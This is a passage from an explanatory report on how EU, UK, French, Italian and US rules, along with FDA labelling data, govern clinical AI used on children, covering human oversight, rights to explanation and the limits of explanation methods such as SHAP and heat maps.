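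Article 13 requires instructions for use that give tool-level information, including the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be unsafe. Where appropriate, this information must also cover how well the tool performs for particular groups of patients and what data the developer used. The instructions must also include information that helps the hospital interpret the output and a description of any technical features that help to explain it. These last two requirements apply only "where applicable", so it is doubtful that every tool must come with a result-level explanation.

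Human oversight is the subject of Article 14, in the same edition. The developer must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, through features built into the product, measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
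- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Suppose a newborn monitor reports seizures that a doctor thinks are only movement. Under Article 14, the doctor must be able to look at the recording and reject the finding. An override button would not help much if the doctor could see only the word "seizure" and not the recording.

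Article 14 of the EU AI Act names only one cognitive bias, automation bias, and requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. It does not set a share of the AI's errors that they must catch. A developer might claim to have met the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual. The article also places the duty on the developer, although the hospital may cause much of the bias. For example, a nurse who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong score because six families are waiting. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes, and that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce.

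### What hospitals must do

A hospital that uses a high-risk tool is a "deployer". Under Article 26 (Commission's edition), it must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the tool and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately.

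The duty to follow instructions could complicate off-label use, which is common in children's medicine. If the instructions exclude patients under 18, a hospital that runs the tool on a 15-year-old probably breaches Article 26, even if a specialist checks the result. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. For a children's sepsis alert, this might mean checking that the record system supplies the child's current weight rather than last year's.

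The Act covers three of the four conditions for effective review that van de Sande and colleagues name: knowledge, authority and the practical ability to intervene. It does not mention the fourth, time, although a regulator could treat time as part of "necessary support". *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) illustrates why time matters with a hypothetical clinic that buys an accurate tool for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment, tells its doctors just to check the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors end up approving nearly everything. If a patient is harmed, a doctor may be blamed for a workflow that the hospital designed, becoming what other scholars have called a "liability sponge". A hospital could set up such a clinic and still have a named, trained and authorised reviewer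 for every case.

From February 2025, Article 4 required organisations that develop or use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026, and organisations must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. These measures must still take account of the people on whom staff will use the system, which gives a children's hospital a reason to train staff on how AI tools fail in children.

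### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86, in the Commission's edition, gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision clearly and meaningfully. Because the decision can be made by a clinician, real human review does not remove the right.

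The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, and most medical AI is high-risk through product law instead. A parent could use the right if their child waited four hours after an emergency triage tool gave a low score, but not if their child had needless hormone treatment because of a bone-age reader's error. The duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them also applies only to Annex III systems.

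| Tool | How it becomes high-risk | Start of high-risk duties | Hospital must tell the family under Article 26 | Right to an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone-age reader | Device law | 2 August 2028 | No | No |
| Sepsis alert on a ward | Device law | 2 August 2028 | No | No |
| Emergency triage score | Annex III, and usually device law too | Probably 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
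| Fever adviser for parents | Device law, and possibly Annex III | 2 August 2028, or earlier if Annex III applies | No hospital is involved | Probably not: a parent at home is not a deployer |
| General-purpose chatbot | Usually neither | None | No | No |

Even for triage, Article 86 may not require explanations yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026 because it is outside the part of the Act that the EU postponed. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and a hospital could argue that until then it has no high-risk systems to explain. Triage tools already on the market may also be exempt from Article 86 as long as their design stays the same.

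### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018, and it covers medical tools whatever their risk class. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. When the decision uses health data, the organisation needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

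Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, says that solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects should not concern a child. A recital is not binding by itself, and Article 22 makes no separate rule for children. In 2018 guidance, European data-protection authorities concluded that there is no absolute ban on such decisions about children, but that organisations should generally not rely on the exceptions in Article 22 to make them unless it is necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. Under the same guidance, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

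The EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring in SCHUFA (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency could explain the score but would not have to, and the lender could not explain it.

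In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court said this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

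### A triage score that the nurse nearly always follows

Suppose an emergency department uses software to sort children by urgency. A nurse sees each score and can change it, but changes only 20 in every 1,000. A child with meningitis who gets a low score could wait for hours, so the score's effect is probably significant enough for Article 22. It is less clear whether the decision is solely automated.

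SCHUFA supports the parents, since a nurse who follows 98% of scores seems to draw strongly on them. But the court was concerned about a gap in legal protection when one company produces a score and another acts on it. Here the hospital both runs the software and employs the nurse, so that gap doesn't arise. A judge might instead ask whether the nurse's review is meaningful.

The 98% agreement rate doesn't show whether the nurse is taking the decision. Suppose the tool is wrong for 50 of the 1,000 children. A perfect reviewer would change those 50 scores and still agree with the tool 95% of the time. If the nurse's 20 changes all correct real errors, the catch rate is 40% and the wrongful override rate is zero. If they all replace right scores with wrong ones, the catch rate is zero, but the agreement rate is still 98%. Better evidence is whether the nurse examines the child before looking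 at the score, has time to disagree, and can change a score without asking permission. A nurse who examines every child and usually agrees is probably taking the decision, but one who clicks "accept" after three seconds probably isn't, and Article 22 would then apply.

The hospital would then need either explicit consent or a law that authorised automated triage on grounds of substantial public interest. A parent waiting with a sick child cannot easily give consent freely, and recital 71 counts against making such decisions about children at all. It would be safer to give the nurse enough time for a real review.

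If Article 22 does apply, the parents can ask how the software produced the score. Following Dun & Bradstreet, the hospital might tell them that the software put their two-year-old in the third category because her oxygen level and breathing rate were normal for her age, and that a breathing rate of 45 would have put her in the second. A list of 200 variables and their weights would not be a sufficient explanation.

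If the nurse's review is real, the parents probably lose the right to an explanation under the GDPR, although they can still ask for a copy of the child's data. Article 86 of the AI Act may then help them. The research group AlgoSoc reads it as a fallback that applies only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. For emergency triage, the two laws together should therefore give parents this right whether or not the nurse's review is real. Neither law gives it to them when a radiologist carefully reviews the output of a bone-age reader.

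### France and Italy

France has had a rule for medical AI since its bioethics law of August 2021. Article L4001-3 of the Public Health Code applies when a health professional uses a medical device whose algorithm learned from large amounts of data. The professional must make sure that the patient has been informed of this and, where relevant, of the resulting interpretation. Professionals must know that the device uses such an algorithm, and must have access to the patient data it used and the results it produced. The algorithm's designers must make sure that users can understand how it works.

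Unlike Article 86, this article covers the bone-age reader. But designers must explain to users how the tool works, which they could arguably do with only general information about the tool. The article has no separate provision for children and does not require the clinician to form an independent opinion before accepting the output.

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, is more explicit about who decides. Under Article 7, AI supports prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but members of the medical profession always make the decision. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use. The law does not specify how a doctor should review the output, and its reference to the medical profession does not fit triage well, since nurses usually carry it out.

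Article 4 of the same law requires parental consent for children under 14 to access AI technologies and for the resulting processing of their personal data. Minors aged 14 to 17 can consent to the data processing themselves if the information they receive is easy to find and understand. The parental consent rule clearly fits a 12-year-old who wants to use a health chatbot. It is less clear whether it applies when a radiologist uses software to read a 12-year-old's X-ray. The reading that it does not apply seems better, because the child does not access anything and because the GDPR generally lets hospitals process health data for care without separate consent. If the rule did apply, a hospital would need a parent's agreement to the software as well as to the X-ray, which could delay care in an emergency.

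### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

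The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept strict limits on those that use health data. Such decisions still require explicit consent, or a basis in law or contract combined with a substantial public interest. A British hospital with the triage tool would therefore face much the same problem as one in Paris or Rome. It would be hard to describe the nurse who accepts a score after three seconds as meaningfully involved, especially because the score is a form of profiling. British courts may take SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet into account, but the judgments do not bind them, because both came after the UK left the EU's legal system.

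The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, enforced by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), govern medical software in Great Britain. They have no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and they put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. The MHRA has said it intends to move some of this software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in health care, and it planned to publish the recommendations for a new framework in 2026. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's device regulations, so the European Commission's December 2025 proposal could change the rules for a children's ward in Belfast but not for one in Glasgow.

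## What clinicians are told about a tool's testing in children

Developers are expected to describe how they tested a tool under both FDA's independent-review criterion and the EU's rules on instructions for use. In the United States, doctors may get this information from four sources before they use a tool on a child. The developer writes the indications for use, the part of a device's labelling that states its purpose and intended patients. FDA publishes a summary of its decision on the device, which may describe the test data. The electronic health record may show some facts about the tool, either beside the output or behind a link. The hospital may write a policy on which patients the tool is for.

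Information about patients' ages can be lost at any of these stages. A company might test a chest X-ray reader on 5,000 adults and write in the indications only that the software analyses chest X-rays. FDA's summary might give the number of images but not the patients' ages, and the record might show only "enlarged heart". Everything a doctor with a three-year-old patient read would then be accurate, but the doctor would have no warning of the error that Erdman and colleagues found in networks trained mostly on adults.

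### Indications for use

FDA's labelling regulations for drugs cover use in children, but its regulations for devices do not require developers to mention age. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined how often developers mention it anyway, using all 952 entries on FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices as of November 2024. A program extracted the text of each device's FDA documents, a language model picked out the indications for use, and people checked the result. Four devices had no indications statement available, which left 948.

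Of those 948 statements, 565 (60%) did not mention age. Most of the other 383 used a broad phrase such as "adult patients" or "all ages", and only 22 gave both a minimum and a maximum age. Labels for 42 devices, 4.4% of the full list, specified ages under 18, and 35 of these devices were also for adults. The other seven entries were exclusively paediatric, but two were modified versions, so they represent five products. The first of the five reached the market in 2020, 25 years after the FDA approved the first AI device. Ten of the 18 clinical areas on the list, including ophthalmology and gastroenterology, had no device with a specific paediatric label.

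The list is broader than AI clinical decision support. About three-quarters of the entries are in radiology, and they include CT and ultrasound equipment as well as image-processing software. Missing information about age probably matters less for software that sharpens an image than for software that identifies a disease. The list omits tools that FDA never reviewed, such as a hospital's own risk scores. When the study appeared in March 2026, FDA had not authorised any device based on a large language model, so a doctor who asked a chatbot about a child had no indications for use to consult.

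### Why one study found 4% and another 17%

Ryan Brewster, Florence Bourgeois and colleagues reported a higher figure in *JAMA Pediatrics*. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children*, they reviewed the FDA's documents for 876 AI devices listed as of March 2024 and found that 149 (17%) were explicitly labelled for children.

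Generic labels account for about 11 of the 13 percentage points between the two studies. Zapotoczny and colleagues put 102 devices in a separate category because their labels mention all ages, or adult and paediatric patients, without giving specific ages. Adding these to the 42 with specific ages makes 144, or 15.1% of the list. The rest of the difference may come from the different dates of the lists or from judgment calls about individual labels. Although the totals are then similar, the two teams may not have counted the same devices.

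| What counts as a device for children | Devices | Share of list |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusively for patients under 18 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Label gives specific ages under 18 | 42 | 4.4% |
| Label gives specific ages under 22 | 116 | 12.2% |
| Specific ages under 18, or a generic "all ages" label | 144 | 15.1% |
| Specific ages under 22, or a generic "all ages" label | 218 | 22.9% |
| Brewster and colleagues' count, from a list of 876 | 149 | 17.0% |

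A generic label is weaker evidence of testing in children than a label that gives specific paediatric ages. Six of the 42 devices with specific ages had a trial registration number, which a reader can use to look up who took part, but none of the 102 with generic labels did. Nearly all of the 102 were radiology devices, and they mostly resembled the devices with no stated age.

### A child of 21

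FDA counts everyone under 22 as paediatric for medical devices, but the upper limit for drugs is 16. Under the device definition, 116 of the AI devices have specific labels that include paediatric patients, but 74 of those are only for people aged 18 or over. A tool can therefore count as paediatric even if every patient on a typical children's ward is too young for it.

The definition has the same effect on devices in general. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* (Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues, 2025) examined 101 high-risk devices, not specifically AI, that FDA had reported to Congress as paediatric between 2008 and 2017. Half were not indicated for anyone under 18, and only seven were suitable for infants. FDA had included some adult devices, such as gastric bands, because they could potentially be used in children. A doctor deciding whether a tool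 suits a four-year-old therefore needs a stated age range, because the word "paediatric" is not a reliable guide.

### What FDA's public summaries add

Even a label with a clear age range doesn't show that the developer tested the tool on patients of those ages. Brewster and colleagues counted 149 devices labelled for children. Developers reported using children's data in development for 19% of them, and validating only on adults for another 15%. For the remaining 66%, they did not report whether they had studied children. Boston Children's Hospital summarises this as only one in five devices having actually used paediatric data. That goes too far, because some developers in the 66% may have used such data without reporting it, although doctors can't make use of testing that isn't reported.

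A device's label can also differ from its public summary. In the 2025 study of high-risk devices, three had indications that listed patients under 18, although their safety summaries described only adult participants. Thirty-three devices had participants under 18 in their studies, but only 13 of those had a specific paediatric age range in their indications. Two of the 33 had included a single 17-year-old.

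Those devices had gone through review routes that require clinical testing. But almost all the AI devices on FDA's list (925 of 952) took the 510(k) route, in which a developer shows that a product is similar enough to one already on the market. The public summaries for 510(k) devices may therefore contain even less about children.

### A thyroid tool with 36% specificity

A tool designed for adults can perform much worse in children with no indication of this on its label. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label*, a commentary by three leaders of a paediatric device consortium, cites an algorithm developed on adults to evaluate thyroid nodules. Its specificity in children was 36%, so it wrongly flagged 64% of those with harmless nodules.

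If 20 of 100 children with nodules had cancer, the tool would flag about 51 of the 80 harmless nodules. Even if it also flagged every cancer, only 20 of its 71 flags would be right. A doctor who knew this would treat a flag as weak evidence. Otherwise, the doctor might assume that the tool works as well as it does in adults and order dozens of needless biopsies.

The commentary does not give the tool's sensitivity in children, the number of children tested or the wording of the label. A tool that raises many false alarms could still be useful if it missed almost no cancers, because a doctor could then rely on its negative results. To judge this, doctors would need the label to give sensitivity and specificity for each age group.

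### Trials and recalls

Few of these devices have trials that show whether patients do better. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched trial registers and the medical literature for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025 (*PLOS Digital Health*, reported by HealthDay, 2026). They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial. Just three devices had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The studies they found often excluded vulnerable groups.

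The search would have missed any trial that was neither registered nor published, and an image-processing program may not need a trial that measures survival. Still, a doctor who looks for evidence that a cleared tool improves children's health will usually find none, and FDA clearance alone does not provide it.

Evidence that missing studies lead to recalls is weaker. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices from authorisation until a recall or August 2024. Forty-three (4.8%) were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with no information on clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be slightly lower than that of devices with published studies or more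 than three times as high. The paper's conclusion that missing information was associated with more recalls is firmer than this interval supports.

The study did not look at children separately. Recalls would be a poor measure of paediatric safety in any case, because companies recall a device after somebody notices a problem, and staff at hospitals that see few infants may not notice if a tool misreads infants' X-rays.

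### Source attributes in the health record

The health record is the document closest to the clinician's decision. The HTI-1 rule from ONC (2024), the federal office that runs the certification programme for health-record software, required certified software to carry background information about predictive tools. Each item was called a source attribute. The rule reached nearly every hospital, because 99% had a certified record system in 2024.

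The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 source attributes and describes the requirement as the closest the country had come to compulsory "model cards", standard summaries of how a model was built and tested. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several of them:

- the tool's developer and source of funding;
- its output, intended use and out-of-scope uses;
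- descriptions of the training and test data;
- whether it uses particular demographic data.

Others covered fairness tests, performance, maintenance and, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, whether the tool had been tested externally. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. They also had to assess and reduce each predictive tool's risks.

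None of the headings on HIMSS's list is specifically about children, but several could include the necessary facts. For a score that predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate, the developer could enter "adults in hospital" as the intended use, "patients under 18" as out of scope, and the age range of the test patients under test data. A nurse who checked could then quickly see that the score was not meant for a six-year-old, but the rule did not require nurses to check.

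In December 2025 the office proposed removing these requirements in a new rule, HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says the office's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The office later dropped many of its other proposals but kept this one. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026. From 28 December it removes every source-attribute requirement, both for predictive tools and for tools based on clinical guidelines or similar evidence, along with the risk-management duties.

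According to the National Law Review, ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible, since few doctors will follow a link about training data in the middle of a shift. But the developers had an interest in ending the requirement, and the information can be useful even if doctors don't read it at the bedside. A hospital committee that reads it once, before buying a tool, can keep that tool off the children's ward for years.

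Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI themselves (The Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026). Developers may keep the feature, and a hospital can demand the same facts in its contract. A children's hospital will probably know to ask about ages, but a general hospital that sees a few children a day may not. Commenters also warned that features outside the certification rules could return as paid extras (The Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

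### Safety ratings and hospital rules

*AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a 2026 statement by several paediatric imaging societies, proposes labelling each tool with a paediatric safety rating, inspired by the age ratings on films and video games, to show which tools need closer oversight. Regulators could make the underlying risk assessments compulsory. The societies also recommend periodic licence renewals so that ratings would not be based indefinitely on old tests.

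The statement also calls for "quantifiable transparency metrics", which in practice means detailed performance figures from sellers by age group, sex, ethnicity and region. These would be more useful to a reviewer than the rating. A single rating suits a film, which has the same content for every viewer, but it would hide the difference if an X-ray reader worked well for 14-year-olds and badly for two-year-olds. The proposal does not set out the rating levels or the evidence needed for each. A rating can't make up for testing a tool on only nine infants, but a table that included the number of infants would show the doctor how few there were.

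The societies want hospitals to add their own rules listing indications and contraindications for each tool. As one example, they say AI is not ready for use in investigations of suspected child abuse. They also warn that in hospitals that treat both adults and children, a triage tool trained on adults could move a child's urgent scan down the queue. A hospital could prevent this with a one-line policy keeping children's scans out of the automated queue, but someone would first have to find out that the tool was trained on adults.

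### Whether compulsory labels would exclude children

Zapotoczny and colleagues want FDA to standardise age labelling in searchable data fields. For a device labelled for all ages, they say FDA should require or strongly encourage the developer to report performance in children, or at least to justify not doing so. In the Baylor commentary, Brandon Hunter, Kolaleh Eskandanian and Chester Koh support more disclosure but warn that it could backfire. A company that has to state whether its device is for children, but gets no help with the cost of testing it on them, could avoid that cost by printing "not indicated for pediatric use" and keep selling to adults.

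The commentary's economic argument is sound, because children are a small market and trials in children are harder to run. The commentary also points out that FDA took longer to review devices with paediatric labels, but the delay looks small. The median review took 162 days, against 134 for other devices, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The cost of collecting data from children is likely to matter more than the delay.

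To offset these costs, Baylor College of Medicine proposes simpler routes to validation, smaller samples, evidence from routine care, and incentives like those for drugs and devices that treat rare diseases. Zapotoczny and colleagues also propose shared paediatric datasets and agreements in which FDA approves a plan for updates in advance, so that a developer could extend an adult label to children as data came in. Hunter, Eskandanian and Koh run a consortium that supports makers of children's devices, so they have a stake in such funding. But Congress set a precedent in drug regulation when it combined requirements and incentives for paediatric research in laws of 2002 and 2003.

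If a tool were labeled "not for patients under 18," doctors would know more than if the label didn't mention children, and in the United States they could generally still use the tool off-label, with more caution. The exclusion could also be lifted later. Seven companies have already extended AI devices to children after starting with labels that were for adults or didn't mention age. The exclusion would do harm if hospitals or insurers treated it as a ban and children lost a tool that worked for them. This risk is greater in Europe, because hospitals there will have to follow the instructions for high-risk tools.

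Regulators could also require companies to report how many children of each age were in the test data, without requiring them to say whether the device is intended for children. Companies already have these numbers or can find them out. Whether to intend a device for children is a commercial decision, and forcing a company to make it early encourages it to say no. Under this rule, a company could report that it had tested the device on no children without ruling out its use in children.

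## Explanations of individual results and whether they expose errors

A doctor may see an explanation of a tool's result for a three-year-old without being able to find out whether the tool was tested on children that age. Developers offer these explanations partly in the hope that clinicians will notice bad reasoning and reject the result. To help, an explanation has to raise the rate at which clinicians reject wrong results without raising the rate at which they reject correct ones so much that the gain disappears. An explanation that only changes clinicians' general trust in the tool will move both rates in the same direction, with greater trust lowering both.

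### Models that people can read directly

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. A points score might add two points for a fever and three for low blood pressure. A decision tree reaches its result through a series of yes-or-no questions. With models like these, the reader sees the model itself and can follow exactly how it got from the inputs to the result.

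A readable model can still be wrong. The pneumonia algorithm that rated patients with asthma as low risk would have been just as wrong if it had been written as a list of points, although a doctor would have had a better chance of spotting the problem. Size also matters, since a doctor can check one decision tree with five questions but not several hundred trees whose predictions are combined.

Writers disagree about which models are interpretable. *Explainable AI* (2025), a review for paediatric surgeons, counts as interpretable both support vector machines, which separate groups of patients by drawing a boundary through the data, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. But Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, counts support vector machines as opaque, and Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning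 Models to Clinicians*, describe XGBoost's family of models as hard for clinicians to interpret. The stricter view fits bedside use better. XGBoost can rank the inputs that matter most across all patients, but a nurse can't tell from that ranking why a particular child got a particular score.

### Shapley values

When nobody can read a model, a second program can estimate how much each input contributed to a result. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* lists among the most common. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the score. The Shapley value of input i is

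φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score the model would give on average if it had only those inputs. The last bracket is therefore the change in the score when i joins the inputs in S. The fraction weights these changes so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally. The values always add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score.

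Shapley values measure how far each input pushed a patient's score above or below the average for a reference group. If that group consists of adults, almost any toddler's heart rate looks high. To compute v(S), the program usually fills in the left-out inputs with values from other patients, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a newborn's weight with a teenager's blood pressure. The values also describe the model's behavior, so an input can have a large value because it tends to accompany sepsis, even if treating it would do nothing for the child.

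### A sepsis score for a crying toddler

Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool estimates a child's risk from heart rate and temperature alone, and alerts the nurse when the estimate reaches 20%. Its average estimate is 4%. For a two-year-old girl with a heart rate of 155 and a temperature of 39.0 °C, it estimates 30%. It would have estimated 14% from her heart rate alone and 8% from her temperature alone.

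Adding the heart rate first raises the score from 4% to 14%, or 10 points. Adding it after the temperature raises the score from 8% to 30%, or 22 points. The Shapley value is the average of the two, 16 points. For the temperature, the two changes are 4 and 16 points, with an average of 10. The screen therefore shows:

average 4 + heart rate 16 + temperature 10 = 30%

The nurse remembers that the child was screaming when a colleague measured her heart rate. She waits until the child has calmed down and measures again. The heart rate is now 120, and the tool gives 8%. If the screen had shown only "30%", she might have called a doctor and started blood tests. The explanation exposed the error because it pointed to the faulty reading and the nurse knew the child had been screaming, which was not in the record.

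She could not have corrected the score by subtracting 16 from 30 to get 14%. In this model, a fast heart rate and a fever together raise the score by 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits these extra points equally between them. Clinicians who treat the numbers as separate causes will therefore misjudge how the score responds when one of them changes.

Now suppose the child was calm and her heart rate really was 155. The screen looks the same. The developer trained the tool mostly on adults, in whom such a heart rate is far more alarming than in a feverish toddler. A model trained on enough toddlers might have given the heart rate 4 points instead of 16, for a total of 18% and no alert. The nurse can confirm the fast heart rate, but nothing on the screen shows that the 16 should have been a 4. If she thinks the alert is out of proportion, she is relying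 on her experience with toddlers.

A missing input can be more dangerous. Suppose the tool also uses lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The sample is still in the laboratory, so the software fills the gap with a typical value. The child's heart rate is near normal, and so is her temperature, because she has had paracetamol. The screen shows:

average 4 + heart rate 1 + temperature 1 + lactate 0 = 6%

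With the real lactate level, the score would have been 35%. A normal result would also show a zero beside lactate, so the nurse has no reason to look again, and the explanation may even make the low score more convincing. A note that the lactate result was not yet available would solve this problem. FDA recommends that software qualifying for its exemption flag missing data, but Shapley values don't do this by themselves.

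Real displays look much like the invented one. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* shows a patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis and lists fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin (a blood protein) as the main reasons, although it uses a different method to calculate how much each factor contributed. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* argues that transparency helps users to detect implausible outputs and to recognise patients outside a tool's scope. The toddler's chart can help the nurse to detect an implausible output, but to recognise a patient outside the tool's scope, the nurse would need to know which patients the developer tested it on.

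### Heat maps, similar cases and stated uncertainty

A list of inputs is of little use for X-rays and scans because the inputs are pixels, so developers colour the parts of the image that most affected the result. A saliency map shows how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM makes a related calculation in a late layer of the network, where each unit covers a larger area of the image, so it produces broad patches of colour.

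Both show which part of the image affected the result, but not what about that part mattered. Suppose one of the networks that Erdman and colleagues tested classified an infant's healthy heart as enlarged. The colour would probably lie over the heart, where a doctor would expect it, and so would not reveal the error.

Heat maps can also mark the wrong place. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays, and all seven located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists did. Hildt describes a study of three networks that classified brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, each with an accuracy above 82%. The researchers explained the results with LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered versions of one case. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network. It was not necessarily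 wrong, because the networks may have relied on different regions, but a doctor could not safely assume that the marked region was the site of the disease.

A tool can also show similar past cases and their outcomes. For the toddler, it might list the five closest matches and report that four had sepsis. This can mislead because it depends on how the software measures similarity, which may take account of heart rate and temperature but not a recent course of chemotherapy. However, similar cases can reveal something that Shapley values do not show. If the screen gives the patients' ages and the youngest is 46, the nurse can see that the tool has little data on toddlers.

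Stated uncertainty indicates how far to rely on a result and can help divide the work between people and software. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this on chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Doctors were more accurate than the model on images where its confidence was low, and the model was often more accurate where the doctors were unsure. Having the model read the images first and leave the uncertain ones to doctors did better than either alone.

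The software calculates its confidence from the patients in its data, so it can report high confidence in a wrong prediction for a patient unlike them. Suppose a tool estimates a 30% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, and 300 of them turn out to have it. The estimate looks reliable for the group as a whole. But if 50 of the patients were toddlers and only five of those had sepsis, the true risk for toddlers was 10%, and the tool overstated it threefold.

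### What researchers have asked staff who treat children

*Explainable AI* describes research on children that used SHAP for malnutrition risk, SHAP and LIME together for autism diagnosis, and Grad-CAM for brain tumours on MRI scans. The explanations showed what each model relied on, but the review reports no test of whether clinicians used them to catch errors. It also cites a systematic review of AI in paediatrics, in which only a minority of studies used any explanation method. In another study it cites, of models for paediatric surgery, 44% of the models were interpretable and 6% were both interpretable and validated on outside data. The 44% depends on what the researchers counted as interpretable, and the dispute over XGBoost shows that this is not settled.

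The review calls for a paediatric benchmark, a standard set of data and tasks for comparing explanation methods. The benchmark could measure how faithfully a method describes a model, but not whether a tired nurse would notice a problem the method reveals. According to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, testing with experts on real tasks takes considerable resources, so researchers often recruit lay people or simplify the task.

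The most detailed study in children's intensive care is from Pittsburgh. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, built a model that predicted which children would die in hospital, then designed five displays of its Shapley values. They showed the displays to 21 nurses and doctors in three focus groups. Nurses tended to prefer simple displays with information they could act on, while doctors wanted to explore the details. Both groups wanted the average risk displayed prominently, because a risk of 40% is easier to interpret when the reader knows that the average is 2%.

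The participants also gave a real example similar to that of the crying toddler. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, can raise a child's predicted risk of death, but staff would worry less if they knew the child was sedated and paralysed during the measurement. They often used the graphs of raw readings to check suspicious values, and they suggested that the model use normal ranges for the child's age. Barda and colleagues had also given the model a separate "missing" category for each input, so the explanation could show a gap in the data instead of presenting it as a normal result. Staff found the displays useful, but the study did not measure whether the displays helped them catch more errors.

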